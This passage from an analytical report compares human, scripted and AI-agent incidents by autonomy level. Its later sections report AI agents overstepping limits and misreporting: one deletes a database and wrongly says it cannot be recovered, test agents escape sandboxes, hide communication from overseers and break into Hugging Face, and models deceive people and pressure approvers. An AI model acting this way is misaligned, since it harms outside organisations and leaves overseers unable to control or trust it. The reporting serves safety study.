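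Duggan tells these stories as warnings, without naming the companies or giving dates, so they are harder to check than the others. But the technical explanation is convincing. Industrial controllers stay in use far longer than office computers, so they often have old processors and slow networks. Their network software may also contain faults that a scan exposes but ordinary use never does. Duggan recommends safer ways to get the same information, such as reading the lists of devices that network equipment already keeps, listening to existing traffic, or following the cables by hand. If testers need an active scan, Duggan recommends running it on a duplicate system.

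### A script and a reviewed procedure

Atlassian, which makes the Jira project-management software, had more safeguards when it deleted hundreds of its customers' sites in April 2022. To remove an outdated app from the sites that still had it, one team asked another to run an existing deletion script, but supplied the identifiers of the whole sites instead of the app's (Atlassian, 2022). The interface the script used accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to, without a warning.

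Atlassian's engineers ran a deletion script with the wrong identifiers after three checks had failed to catch the mistake. A colleague reviewed which function the script called and how, but not the identifiers. A run in a test environment couldn't reveal the problem because the identifiers didn't exist there. A run on 30 live sites worked correctly because their identifiers dated from before the mix-up. The next run deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

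Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. Atlassian had good backups and kept data loss to about five minutes, but it had prepared to restore single sites, not hundreds at once. The script had also deleted customers' contact details and the web addresses they needed to file a support request. The first restoration method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch, and would have taken three weeks to restore everyone. After four days the engineers devised a method that had about half as many steps and took around 12 hours per site.

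Optus's accident happened while its contractor, Nokia, was carrying out a planned upgrade of 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well, according to *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on Lorin Hochstein's blog Surfing Complexity about the independent review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott. The sixteenth firewall was a type that doesn't normally need to be isolated during an upgrade, but an Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate it "to err on the side of caution".

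Isolating a firewall is safe only if somebody also diverts the traffic that passes through it. Optus's instructions did not clearly ask for this. According to an account by the trade publication CommsDay, republished by TelSoc, Nokia chose a written procedure from 2022 that left out the diversion, and the omission got through three peer reviews. Nokia also classified the work as having no impact, so the work did not get a deeper engineering review.

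An engineer locked the equipment shortly after midnight on September 18, 2025. Ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but 455 of 605 attempted calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, failed, AAP reports. Chisholm, speaking for the government's communications department in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, linked the outage to three deaths. Early reports linked it to four, according to Information Age. These links don't establish that the people would have lived if the calls had connected.

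The repair took minutes, but the outage lasted about 14 hours because nobody recognised it. An alert went off minutes after the work began, and Nokia dismissed it as a side effect of the upgrade. Optus asked whether a later alert had the same cause, but nobody investigated. Engineers checking the work missed a rise in failed calls, and Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid a regional failure. Five customers phoned to report the problem, but the call centre didn't pass on any of their reports. Optus tested the emergency number only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m. Optus told Nokia to unlock the equipment.

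An earlier precaution may have made the outage worse. The regulator was worried about one model of Google phone, so Optus had cut the time a phone spends trying to connect an emergency call from 600 seconds to 10 to make phones retry sooner. The review found that the shorter setting seems to have made phones less likely to reach another company's network, and Optus has since restored the longer one.

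The legal costs are still uncertain. In July 2026, the Australian communications regulator took Optus's mobile subsidiary to court over 1,005 alleged breaches (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, or about A$251 million in total, though a court could order far less.

### Autonomy levels of these accidents

COAST covers security tools, so strictly it applies only to the Sandia cases, but its definitions fit other commands just as well. Nearly all of these actions were at CL0, where a person starts each operation.

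| Action | COAST level | Main loss | Length of the disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping sweep near robot arms | CL0 | None, by luck | Not reported |
| Ping sweep in a chip factory | CL0 | $50,000 of wafers | Not reported |
| Security test at a gas utility | CL0 to CL2, depending on the tools | Gas supply | 4 hours |
| GitLab's deletion | CL0 | Over six hours of data | About 18 hours |
| Amazon's removal of servers | CL0 | File storage across a region | 4 hours 17 minutes |
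| Atlassian's deletion script | CL1 | Access to 883 sites | Up to 14 days |
| Optus's locked equipment | CL0 | 455 emergency calls | About 14 hours |

The ping sweeps would be at CL1 if the testers had set them to repeat automatically. The consultants at the gas utility may have used anything from single commands to a chain of scripted attacks, but no tool at that time could plan its own work as a CL3 system does.

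Atlassian's script is at CL1 because it repeated one type of operation under rules that people had written. It is the least manual of these cases, but people still decided on the deletion, supplied the list and started the run.

Feng and colleagues' scale doesn't apply to any of these accidents, because no AI agent was involved. The people who typed single commands were much like a Level 1 user, who plans the work and calls on a tool when needed. The Atlassian engineers are harder to compare with any of the scale's five users. They specified every target in advance, like an operator, but once the script was running they could only watch it or stop it, like an observer.

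### Why small mistakes caused large losses

The mistakes were ordinary. One engineer used the wrong server, another entered a wrong value, a team at Atlassian sent the wrong list, and the procedure at Optus lacked a step. Mistakes like these usually waste a few minutes, but these did far more damage because of what the commands could affect.

People chose the actions, but the tools and their permissions determined how much damage those actions could do. If GitLab's engineer had made the same mistake between two test servers, hardly anyone would have noticed. Amazon's employee had permission to remove servers because routine maintenance required it, but the tool also allowed removing more than the service could spare. At Atlassian, the same interface could delete either a small app or everything a customer had stored, depending only on the identifier it was given.

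The Sandia cases fit this explanation less well. The person running the ping sweep had no permission to move a robot arm, and the tool had no function for doing so. The damage occurred because equipment on the network was fragile, which a review of the tool's permissions would not have revealed. The Security Autonomy Matrix from SANS treats reading as an action that changes nothing. That is reasonable for office computers, but on an old industrial network a request for information can stop a machine.

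Speed mattered most at Atlassian. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then and had nearly 600 left. But Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm, because the script was using a standard deletion process, and staff didn't connect the complaint with the script until 52 minutes after it finished. A pause after the first few sites on the new list would probably have saved the rest. At Optus a single command caused all the damage, so slowing it down would not have helped.

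Recovery depends on both detecting a fault and repairing it, and the accidents differ in which of the two went wrong. GitLab's engineer noticed the mistake quickly, but repairing it took most of a day, and good backups would have helped. They would not have helped Optus, which could have repaired its fault in minutes at any time after midnight but didn't detect it until the afternoon.

Human review did not always catch errors either. Atlassian's reviewer and Nokia's three reviewers all approved work that contained the error, which is consistent with the experiments on approval gates. Nokia's reviewers at least had the whole procedure to review, but the error was a missing step, which is harder to notice than a wrong one.

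More automation might have prevented some of these accidents. GitLab lists the lack of an automatic way to rebuild the second server as one of the causes, and a tested program wouldn't have mixed up two windows. But a program can also repeat a person's mistake hundreds of times, as Atlassian's did, and people can limit the damage, as the GitLab engineer who made the extra copy did.

### What the organisations changed

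Most of the remedies limit what a command can do or make its effects easier to reverse. Few require another person to approve the command.

| Case | Limits on reach or speed | Faster detection or recovery | More help or checking by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's advice | Passive methods, duplicate systems, separate networks | Staff ready to take manual control | Warn operators before a test |
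| GitLab | None, by choice | Hourly snapshots, monitored backups, automatic restoration tests | Command prompts that identify the server |
| Amazon | Slower removal, a minimum capacity, smaller partitions | Smaller partitions, which restart faster | None announced |
| Atlassian | Fewer services able to delete, a block on bulk deletion | Delayed deletion, recovery exercises | A standard review for deletions |
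| Optus | None among the three reported in May 2026 | Automatic test calls | A full-time monitoring team, direct escalation from customer service |

GitLab and Amazon disagreed about whether to restrict commands. GitLab argued that making one delete command safer protects only against that command, while data can be lost in many other ways, including disk failure. It preferred to let engineers make mistakes and recover quickly. Amazon changed the tool so that it cannot take any part of S3 below its minimum capacity.

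Each choice suits the company's own accident. GitLab's engineers needed to delete directories for many reasons, and a general block would have interfered with their work. Amazon had one frequent operation that became dangerous at a clear point, so it could set a limit that would rarely interfere with normal work. Unlike a human approver, such a limit also works equally well late at night and after a thousand routine commands. It would also stop an AI agent that entered the same wrong value.

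Atlassian's main remedy was "soft deletion", which keeps the data for a time so that staff can restore it. In a progress report that November, Atlassian (2022) described a planned feature that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users can't open a suspended site, so a mistaken deletion would still interrupt their work. But an administrator could ask for the site back within those 14 days, and Atlassian would no longer have to rebuild it from backups. The company also planned to test each new deletion process on its own sites first.

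Optus (2026) reports progress on three changes so far: wider automatic testing of emergency calls, a team that monitors the service around the clock, and a direct line to that team for customer service staff. These changes could greatly shorten an outage like this one, though none would stop an engineer from locking the wrong equipment. The 455 failed calls average about 33 an hour over 14 hours. If Optus had discovered the fault within an hour, perhaps 33 calls would have failed, and probably fewer, since people make fewer calls just after midnight.

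### Human error in outage statistics

Industry surveys often estimate the share of outages caused by human error. The estimates depend heavily on the definition of human error, and these accidents would be hard to classify.

GitLab's and Amazon's outages count as accidents caused by people acting by hand even under a narrow definition, in which somebody enters the wrong thing. Atlassian's is doubtful, because the people who ran the script used exactly the identifiers they had received. Optus's might not count at all, since the engineer who locked the equipment followed the approved procedure. All of them count if the definition covers any outage to which a person's mistake contributed, but that definition would also cover nearly every other outage, because a person designed, configured or failed to replace whatever broke.

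The organisations also disagree about the term "human error". Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, told the Senate that choosing the wrong plan was "a human error", according to Information Age, but Atlassian holds that "people don't cause incidents" and that systems allow mistakes to happen. GitLab's investigators kept asking why each event had occurred. Their first answer was that someone had deleted the wrong directory. Their fifth was that a troll had reported a GitLab employee for abuse, which led a background program to start deleting the employee's data and added to the load on the database. A survey could record the cause as human error, a spike in load or a badly designed abuse system, depending on where the investigators stopped.

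The Schott review lists ten mistakes and attributes them to carelessness and a failure to follow procedures. Hochstein objects in Surfing Complexity that none of the ten involved breaking a procedure, and that the engineer who did the upgrade followed the chosen procedure correctly. He overstates this slightly, since the first mistake listed is that some engineers missed project meetings. But he is right that the review doesn't explain why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure or why three reviewers thought it was complete. Recording an outage like this simply as "procedure not followed" would lead managers to demand more discipline, when the procedure itself was wrong.

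Even with a perfect definition of human error, the share of outages it causes would not measure how risky manual work is. Suppose a company has 20 outages a year and human error causes ten of them. If better power supplies prevent five of the others, the human share rises from 50% to 67%, although people make as many mistakes as before. The share also depends on how much work people do. If people make every change by hand, all the outages that follow a bad change will result from manual work.

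### The missing denominator

These accidents prove Securify's narrower point, that an action at the lowest autonomy level can be catastrophic, though one well-documented case would have been enough. They can't show how often manual actions are catastrophic, because nobody has counted the ones that caused no harm.

The number of commands that people run by hand without an accident must be enormous. AWS describes removing servers as a routine operation that it has relied on since S3 began. At GitLab, an engineer had emptied the correct directory earlier on the night of the accident. Suppose, for illustration, that only one manual command in ten million causes a serious outage, and that the engineers at each of 1,000 companies type a million commands a year in total. There would still be 100 serious outages a year, enough to fill a long and alarming report, even though each command would be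 very safe.

A few recorded successes are weak evidence that an action is safe. Optus had completed 15 upgrades successfully, but a run that long would happen about one time in 20 even if each upgrade had an independent 18% chance of failing. The sixteenth upgrade also used a different method, which makes the record weaker evidence still. TelSoc notes that engineers hadn't isolated the equipment in any of the six earlier upgrades of the same type. Atlassian's 30 successful deletions had the same weakness, because the later deletion used the same script but a list from a different source. To estimate the risk of an action, an analyst has to count the times people did it in the same way.

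Choosing cases for their bad outcomes also makes it hard to identify causes. Each of these organisations lacked some safeguard, but so do many that have never had a serious accident. Untested backups clearly made GitLab's accident worse, but if most companies have untested backups, finding them at GitLab doesn't show that they make accidents more likely. An investigator would need to compare companies that had accidents with similar companies that didn't.

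These cases also cannot show that manual work is more dangerous than work by an AI agent. They all have low autonomy levels because this section covers only people acting by hand. A collection of accidents caused by agents would likewise have higher levels.

Companies could collect some of the missing figures themselves. Amazon's tool now blocks any command that would remove too many servers, so Amazon could log the blocked commands and calculate how often people enter a dangerous value, as a share of all commands. The log would include mistakes that did no damage, which post-mortems almost never record.

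## Deliberate damage done by hand and by fixed programs

An engineer who deletes the wrong files by mistake usually stops when she notices, but someone who wants to do damage keeps going, chooses the most valuable target within reach, and may erase the logs or backups that other people need to repair the damage. In the simple loss formula, intent raises the chance that an action is harmful to nearly 1 and often increases the loss. The autonomy level stays the same because a person still chooses and starts each command.

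### Sewage in Maroochy Shire

In early 2000, Vitek Boden used a stolen radio and control equipment to send commands to the newly installed system that controlled the sewers of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, Australia. The commands caused repeated faults from late January to April 23, according to CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), part of an American programme for protecting industrial equipment. Boden had worked on the project for a contractor, and the council had then refused him a full-time job.

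MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach*, an entry in the research organisation's catalogue of attacks, says 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped, while *Case Profile*, from Tofino Security, a company that sells industrial security products, gives a figure of up to a million. The sewage reached parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. It polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area, killed marine life and turned a creek black. Boden also shut an investigator out of the network for a time, leaving the investigator unable to monitor or control the system.

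A court sentenced Boden to two years in prison and ordered him to pay the council A$13,110.77, according to a news item on the security site HITB (2001). That sum is a poor measure of the loss because it compensated only the council. The cleanup took days, and the fish deaths were irreversible.

Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, call Boden's actions a targeted attack by a "knowledgeable person". His knowledge of the system let him use ordinary control commands to do damage that a stranger would have struggled to do. On COAST, each of those commands would be at CL0, like the typed command that took down part of Amazon S3. But Boden could continue for about three months, whereas Amazon's employee made a single mistake. The system was new, so its operators could easily have blamed the problems on the installation.

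### Retaliation at a federal contractor

Opexus, a company in Washington, hosts records for US government agencies. Its software handles audits, investigations and requests for public records. In 2023 and 2024 it hired twin brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, as engineers. Both had served prison sentences for computer crimes, including a conspiracy to break into a government computer. Opexus fired them in an online meeting on February 18, 2025, after learning about their convictions.

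The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives prosecutors' account of the next hour. The company disabled Sohaib's network connection and Windows account at about 4:50 p.m. About five minutes later, Sohaib tried to get into the network and failed, but Muneeb's access still worked and he got in. At 4:56 Muneeb locked other users out of one agency's database and gave the command to delete it. Two minutes later he deleted a live Department of Homeland Security database. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, an average of one every 35 seconds. He then copied about 1,805 Equal Employment Opportunity Commission files to a USB drive.

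This case shows the effect of permissions unusually clearly, because the brothers had the same grievance, similar training and the same few minutes, and both were working by hand. The company had closed one brother's account, so he could delete nothing, but it had left the other's open, and he could delete almost a hundred databases.

Accounts differ on how many databases were destroyed and how long it took. Mandiant, a security firm that investigated the breach, counted more than 30, according to *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a Bloomberg News report reprinted by Claims Journal. Prosecutors put the number at 96 and repeated it after the trial. They also wrote after the trial that the deletions took "several hours", although in the indictment they span no more than 56 minutes.

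Two of the company's main systems went down, and some data was permanently lost. Several agencies told people that the contractor's failure had lost any records requests filed in the four days starting February 14. At the Export-Import Bank, the problem affected every request submitted between February 18 and March 18. A year later Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate HELP Committee (2026), was still asking Opexus whether it had recovered the databases.

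Prosecutors alleged a loss of at least $5,000, but that is only the threshold for the charge, so the actual loss is unclear. A smaller act of revenge gives some idea of the possible loss. Maxwell Schultz of Ohio, whose employer had also dismissed him, caused more than $860,000 in losses and received 24 months in prison, according to Insurance Journal's *Ohio Man Sentenced for Causing $860K in Computer Fraud Losses* (2026). Schultz used another employee's account, so closing his own would not have been enough.

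Both Akhters signed plea agreements on April 15, 2026. Muneeb pleaded guilty that day to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib backed out partway through his hearing, when the judge asked whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) let prosecutors use the statement of facts he had signed. On May 7 a jury convicted him of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. The judge was due to sentence him on September 9, but the department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, last updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on December 16, 2026, without identifying which brother it is for.

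Autonomy scales generally treat the user as the person who catches the system's mistakes, but in this case the user was the threat. An approval gate that asked Muneeb to confirm each deletion would not have stopped him. A gate that required a second person's approval might have stopped him, and so might a compulsory delay like the one Atlassian planned, if an administrator could not cancel it. Both measures would also have protected the company from an honest mistake.

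### Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid, almost exactly a year apart, come much closer than the Boden and Akhter cases to showing what happens when software takes over the attacker's work. The Boden and Akhter attacks have no automated versions to compare them with. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of a single Russian military intelligence unit over both grid attacks. In each, the intruders spent months inside the victims' networks and then cut the power by opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect parts of a grid.

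| | December 23, 2015 | December 17, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| What opened the breakers | Intruders, by remote control | Software written for the purpose |
| Part of the grid | Three regional distribution companies | One transmission substation near Kyiv |
| Power lost | About 225,000 customers | About a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at the time |
| Length of the outage | One to six hours | A little over an hour |
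| Closest COAST level | CL0 | CL2 |

The figure of 225,000 comes from ICS-CERT, the US government team that then handled industrial security. Ukrenergo, the state company that runs the transmission network, reported the size of the second outage as a share of electricity, so the two outages can't be compared by number of customers. Both times, staff restored power fairly quickly by working the equipment by hand, but the three companies' control centres were still not fully working two months after the first attack.

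On these figures, the attack that relied more on software seems to have done less harm. Investigators have disagreed about whether the attackers intended this. The security companies ESET and Dragos published the first analyses of the software in June 2017. ESET's researchers found it hard to explain why such sophisticated software had caused such a small outage, and mentioned a common theory that the attack was a test.

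In 2019 Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, proposed a more alarming explanation, that the attackers meant the blackout to be only the first stage. The software also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment from dangerous conditions. Had this worked, engineers hurrying to restore power might have damaged the equipment without realising it was unprotected, and repairs could have taken weeks or months. In Slowik's account, the second stage failed because of mistakes in the attackers' software. His theory explains why they included a component that a simple blackout did not need, but he was still inferring their intentions from what they left behind.

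If Slowik is right, the second attack was more ambitious than the first, even though it had a smaller effect. In that case, comparing only the outages would understate the danger of the software, because bugs limited what it did. A person at the controls might have noticed that the commands were having no effect and corrected them, but a fixed program could only continue as written.

Even without this dispute, two attacks could not establish a general rule. They struck different parts of the grid, and a transmission substation can serve far more people than a local one. The second attack happened just before midnight on a Saturday, when demand was low, and Ukrainian engineers had learned from the first. Any of these differences could have affected the outage more than the software did. Even if the attacks had matched in every other way, a single comparison could not show how much of the difference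 was due to chance.

The levels in the table also describe only the tool used in the final step. Skilled people worked for months before each blackout, and an analyst who graded each operation as a whole might reasonably give both attacks the same level.

### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm spread around the world from Ukraine on June 27, 2017, making the computers it reached unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had no working way to restore the data. US prosecutors later charged officers of the same Russian unit with this attack as well.

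Nobody directed the worm's individual steps. According to *Wired*'s 2018 account, it took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. An attacker or defender watching it could hardly have intervened in that time. The worm even reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, which suggests that its creators had lost control of where it spread.

The usual estimate of the total damage is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to the president, confirmed to *Wired*. The government has not published the calculation, so the total is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The figures for individual companies are better supported, though they can change too.

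| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck, medicines | $870 million |
| FedEx, through its European subsidiary TNT Express | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain, building materials | $384 million |
| Maersk, shipping | $300 million |
| Mondelez, food | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser, household goods | $129 million |

These six losses add up to about $2.3 billion, less than a quarter of the White House total. The rest would have to come from the many other victims, including much of Ukraine's government and economy. In a later dispute with its insurers, Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion, more than 50% above the figure in the table.

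Maersk's recovery depended on luck, as GitLab's had five months earlier. The worm destroyed nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to the company's network. One copy survived in the Ghana office because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Maersk then reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days.

NotPetya would rate only CL2 under COAST because it did no reasoning. Yet it ran without human involvement after its release and caused some of the largest losses of any program.

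Securify claims that autonomy and risk are separate. NotPetya was so destructive largely because it acted on a huge number of computers without waiting for anyone, which counts against the claim if autonomy means the absence of a person. If autonomy means that the machine chooses its own steps, NotPetya supports the claim, because the worm followed a fixed program. In the loss formula, the number of actions was enormous and the interception rate was close to zero on most of the networks it reached.

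It is hard to say whether the ability to reason would have made NotPetya more or less destructive. A program that could tell where it was might have stopped at Ukraine's borders, if its creators had wanted that. It might also have found ways into the networks that NotPetya couldn't enter, or looked for the backups that saved some victims.

### Fewer attackers, less skill, more targets

People who fear autonomy can accept all of these cases and still object that they show how severe one incident can be, not how much total harm autonomy could cause. A single manual act can be catastrophic, but a person can attack only so many places in a day and needs to know how. If software removes those limits, it can raise total harm even when no single incident is worse than what Boden or Muneeb Akhter did by hand.

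This calculation separates the two quantities. The total loss from attacks is the product of the number of attackers, the number of targets each one tries, the share of attempts that succeed, and the average loss per success. The numbers here are invented.

| | Attackers | Targets each | Success rate | Loss per success | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people working by hand | 10 | 1 | 50% | $1 million | $5 million |
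| Less skilled people with an autonomous tool | 100 | 20 | 5% | $1 million | $100 million |

The tool succeeds only a tenth as often as an expert, and each success causes the same loss, but total losses are still 20 times as large. A study of these figures that measured only severity per incident would miss this effect of autonomy. Securify's statement that a CL0 action can be catastrophic would be true in both rows.

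The real cases support this argument's claim about scale. Boden spent about three months on one council's sewers, while NotPetya hit companies on several continents within hours. Muneeb Akhter worked both by hand and with programs. Besides deleting databases, he took about 5,400 usernames and passwords and wrote scripts to test them on a hotel chain's website, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Testing them by hand at one a minute would take 90 hours. The scripts did no reasoning either, so simple automation was enough to reach that scale.

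The cases provide less evidence about skill, because a well-funded military unit carried out both Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya. Writing the 2016 software took expert knowledge of grid equipment, and its developers still made serious mistakes. Once a skilled person has written a fixed program, others can run it without understanding it, but only against targets similar to those it was written for.

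Reasoning could matter most here because an agent that can study an unfamiliar network and correct its own errors might replace the expert whom a fixed program still needs for each new kind of target. Espionage in which an AI agent does much of the intruders' work is more direct evidence of this than any attack by a fixed program.

The Akhter case is a weak example of AI substituting for skill. Prosecutors say the brothers asked an AI tool for database commands they didn't know. But both questions quoted in the indictment were about erasing logs, and Muneeb asked the first at 4:59 p.m., after he had deleted the Homeland Security database. The brothers also had master's degrees in computer engineering and could probably have found the answers elsewhere, though the tool may have saved them a few minutes when time was short.

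This use of AI would still be at CL0, the lowest level on the COAST scale, because a person typed the commands. If chatbots did let many unskilled people carry out attacks that once needed an expert, the harm would rise but the level would not. The argument about skill is therefore only partly about autonomy, since good advice can spread an ability as well as an agent can.

Software also can't supply everything an attacker needs. Boden had inside knowledge and stolen equipment, and Muneeb had an account that his employer had forgotten to close. A cheap agent doesn't increase the number of dismissed engineers who still have administrator access, though it could help each of them do more before somebody closes the account. Muneeb deleted about 96 databases in 56 minutes, and a program with the same access could have deleted far more. Sohaib could not have used such a program because his account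 no longer worked.

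## Incidents involving AI agents at different levels of human involvement

Boden, Muneeb Akhter and the creators of NotPetya all intended to do damage. An AI agent can also do damage that nobody intended, because it works out its own steps. But people were closely involved in some of the best-known incidents with AI agents, and in one of them a person took the harmful step.

### Acting on an agent's advice

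In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A Meta engineer had an in-house AI agent analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without approval, according to The Information, which saw the company's incident report. When an employee acted on the flawed advice, engineers could see large amounts of company data that they were not authorized to see. The exposure lasted over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, and nearly two hours according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*.

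Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The company confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled", so the known harm is the exposure itself. Later reports rely on The Information's account of internal documents and don't independently confirm the details.

An employee carried out the harmful step, a low-autonomy action, using their own permissions. The agent had posted to the forum with more autonomy than it should have had, but a forum post can't expose a database by itself. An agent whose suggestions a person carries out is at Level 1 or 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and in security work it would be at CL0 on COAST.

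The employee could have prevented the exposure by checking the advice first. Requiring approval for the post would have helped only if the engineer who consulted the agent had noticed the mistake. A human colleague could have posted the same bad advice, so it is hard to say how much the agent added to the risk.

### Giving an agent instructions

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders. Lemkin was directing the agent himself. He had spent several days building an application with it and had told it to change nothing more without his permission. The deleted data included records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent then told him nothing could restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature, and it worked.

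Lemkin was talking to the agent throughout, which suggests Level 3, where the user is a consultant. But the agent could run a destructive command without asking, so Level 4 fits at least as well. Lemkin had told the agent to ask first, but nothing enforced that instruction, and Reavis calls such limits meaningless.

An approval gate would probably have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin was paying attention and expected no changes. Without one, he could only discover the deletion afterwards. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This change removes a permission without changing the agent's autonomy.

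When a GitLab engineer deleted a live database by hand, the company lost more data than Lemkin did when an agent deleted his, because most of GitLab's backups had failed. In these two cases, the size of the loss depended more on whether the data could be recovered than on whether a person or an agent ran the command.

### Approving a few decisions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes intruders who gave an agent much more freedom. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some attempts succeeded.

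Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, by Anthropic's estimate. The group had misled Claude into treating the operation as defensive work for a security company, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. People chose the targets and made a handful of other decisions, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it and which data to take.

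The estimate measures the agent's share of the work, not its share of control. People kept 10 to 20% of the work, including the decisions that determined who was harmed. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the operators were approvers, which is Level 4. On COAST, the agent was at CL3, or CL4 if one counts the attack code it wrote for particular targets.

The operators could have stopped the campaign at any of their decision points but, like Muneeb Akhter, they intended the harm. Anthropic stopped it by banning the accounts. The agent began with no legitimate access to any of the targets, so reviewing its permissions would not have limited the damage.

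The campaign is the best evidence so far that an agent can replace some of an intruder's labour, but it doesn't show how much, because Anthropic doesn't say how many people took part or how many organisations the same group could have attacked by hand. Anthropic also doesn't name the victims or estimate their losses. The agent wasted some of its operators' time with mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the intruders had their own reasons to keep checking its output.

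### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone approving their actions. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, without reaching the internet or one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

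Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, then a way onto the internet, and used both against Hugging Face between July 10 and July 13.

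According to OpenAI's longer technical report, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's production systems and took full control of at least one machine. They collected passwords and other credentials, copied some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company still had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials, hire forensic specialists and report the intrusion to law enforcement. Neither company says how much the incident cost.

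This is Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where a person can only watch the agent and switch it off. On COAST it began as CL5, but even CL5 requires a system to stay within its scope, so no COAST level applied once the agents left the sandbox. The CL5 label would have described their supervision correctly but wrongly implied that they would stay in the sandbox.

OpenAI staff had several chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using such a board to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlighted this decision. On July 4, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal service.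 OpenAI rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the board, and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents had a new board by the next day.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence of its own agents' involvement until July 20, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems. Meanwhile, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

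OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and staff had let the test continue after receiving an alert in June. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

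### Other agents that left their tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The supervision was much the same as in OpenAI's tests, so these cases also start at Level 5 and CL5.

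The behaviour was narrower, though. Anthropic reports that each case involved a single Claude agent, which kept working on its assigned exercise, did not hide its actions, and in some cases tried to stop. The false description of the test may explain part of the behaviour, but not all of it. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged the higher risk of real harm but still attacked.

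The UK AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, deliberately allowed internet access when it tested the same model. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Liu and Gold of CNN report that the model used fake identities to deceive people and tried to plant malicious code. The institute also saw models pressure a human approver, which it had not seen before. The experiments on approval gates studied people who were tired, hurried or poorly informed. An approver who also faces a persuasive agent could do worse.

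### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still inside the company's own network, an Anthropic agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and its job was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips.

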